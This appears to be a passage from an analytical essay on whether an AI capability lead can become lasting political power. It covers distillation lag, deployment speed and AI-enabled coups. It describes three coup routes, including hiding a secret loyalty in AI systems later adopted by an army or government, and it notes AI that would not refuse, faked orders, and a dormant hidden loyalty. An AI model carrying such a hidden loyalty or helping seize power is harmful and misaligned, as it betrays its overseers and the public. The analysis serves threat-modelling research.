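A follower can distil only the models it can access. If the leader uses each new model privately for four months before selling it, and the follower then needs three months to distil it, the follower stays seven months behind however fast the leader moves. If the leader's pace doubles, that seven-month gap represents as much progress as 14 months did before. A leader could protect its lead by keeping its best models private for longer, but it would lose revenue that pays for chips and research. An intelligence agency doesn't lose revenue by keeping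 an exploit secret, because it never depended on selling the exploit.

A company that learns from a model's answers also doesn't get the training methods or data centres behind it. Distillation may therefore be better at keeping a follower close than at helping it overtake, as Gan's model also suggests.

### From better AI to political power

To turn a better model into political power, its owner has to deploy it, get institutions to cooperate and control enough force to deal with those that refuse. The gain lasts only if the owner also does something that rivals can't reverse by catching up.

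Deploying a new AI capability can take longer than the lead lasts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that people and organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which limits how fast AI changes the world. An army that takes two years to approve new software gets little from a six-month lead. Deployment is quicker in hacking, propaganda and AI research, because the leader can do most of the work from its own data centres.

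In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old pace, each calendar year would bring if AI could do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries and robotics. If the answer is 1.5, a six-month lead on the same path is worth nine months of hardware progress at the old pace, and if it is ten, the lead is worth five years. Many people who expect very capable AI soon but aren't very worried about it seem to assume an answer near the low end.

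In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who try to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many of them carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers voted against the decree within hours. AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials might not refuse.

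Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to a coup. A leader could openly make AI systems loyal to himself. Someone could hide a secret loyalty in systems that the army or government later adopts. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that is very good at tasks such as strategy and hacking.

Only exclusive access depends directly on being ahead, but the people it must exclude are opponents at home. Poland's government had Pegasus and the opposition did not, and other countries' ability to buy it did not affect that contest. If a group inside the United States used exclusive AI to take over the government, the old government would not be restored just because China matched the model a month later. Giving courts, opposition parties and the public access to equally good AI would do more to prevent such a coup than a lead over China.

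According to Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Christiano thought that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a smaller organisation could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company with better technology using lobbying and activism to take over the US government rather than fight it. A company could plausibly win a few laws or contracts this way, but to control the whole government it would have to influence many people who also listen to others, and the army would have to accept the result.

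Taking control of an army may require less firepower than it seems. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers in a coup mostly try to join whichever side they expect to win. A group that controls communications for a few hours can make its victory look inevitable, and AI might help by faking orders or broadcasts. Even a very short AI lead would be long enough to do this. A group that could not win soldiers over would need machines to replace them. No country has yet replaced most of its soldiers with machines, and building enough to do so would probably take years.

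Force between countries is different because a state with nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate even if its rival's AI is years ahead. To prevent retaliation, the leading country would have to find the submarines or stop the missiles, and both require large amounts of equipment as well as clever plans. Kokotajlo's historical examples come mostly from before 1945, when a technological lead faced no such obstacle.

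Some of the leader's actions would have effects that last after rivals catch up. A rival can't bring back murdered opponents, and a better model won't by itself remove judges appointed by a new regime. Others may still reverse some of these effects, as Polish voters did when they removed PiS from government, but that depends on institutions the leader has failed to capture.

An AI lead behaves most like an exploit when the leader uses it to plant a secret loyalty. The leader might need its advantage only once, to hide the loyalty where nobody else's tools could detect it. The loyalty could then stay dormant until long after rivals had caught up, just as an implant can stay in a network after a patch has closed the way in. However, a rival with an equally good model might also be better at finding what the leader had hidden, so this gain, unlike the seizure of a government, could still disappear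 with the lead.
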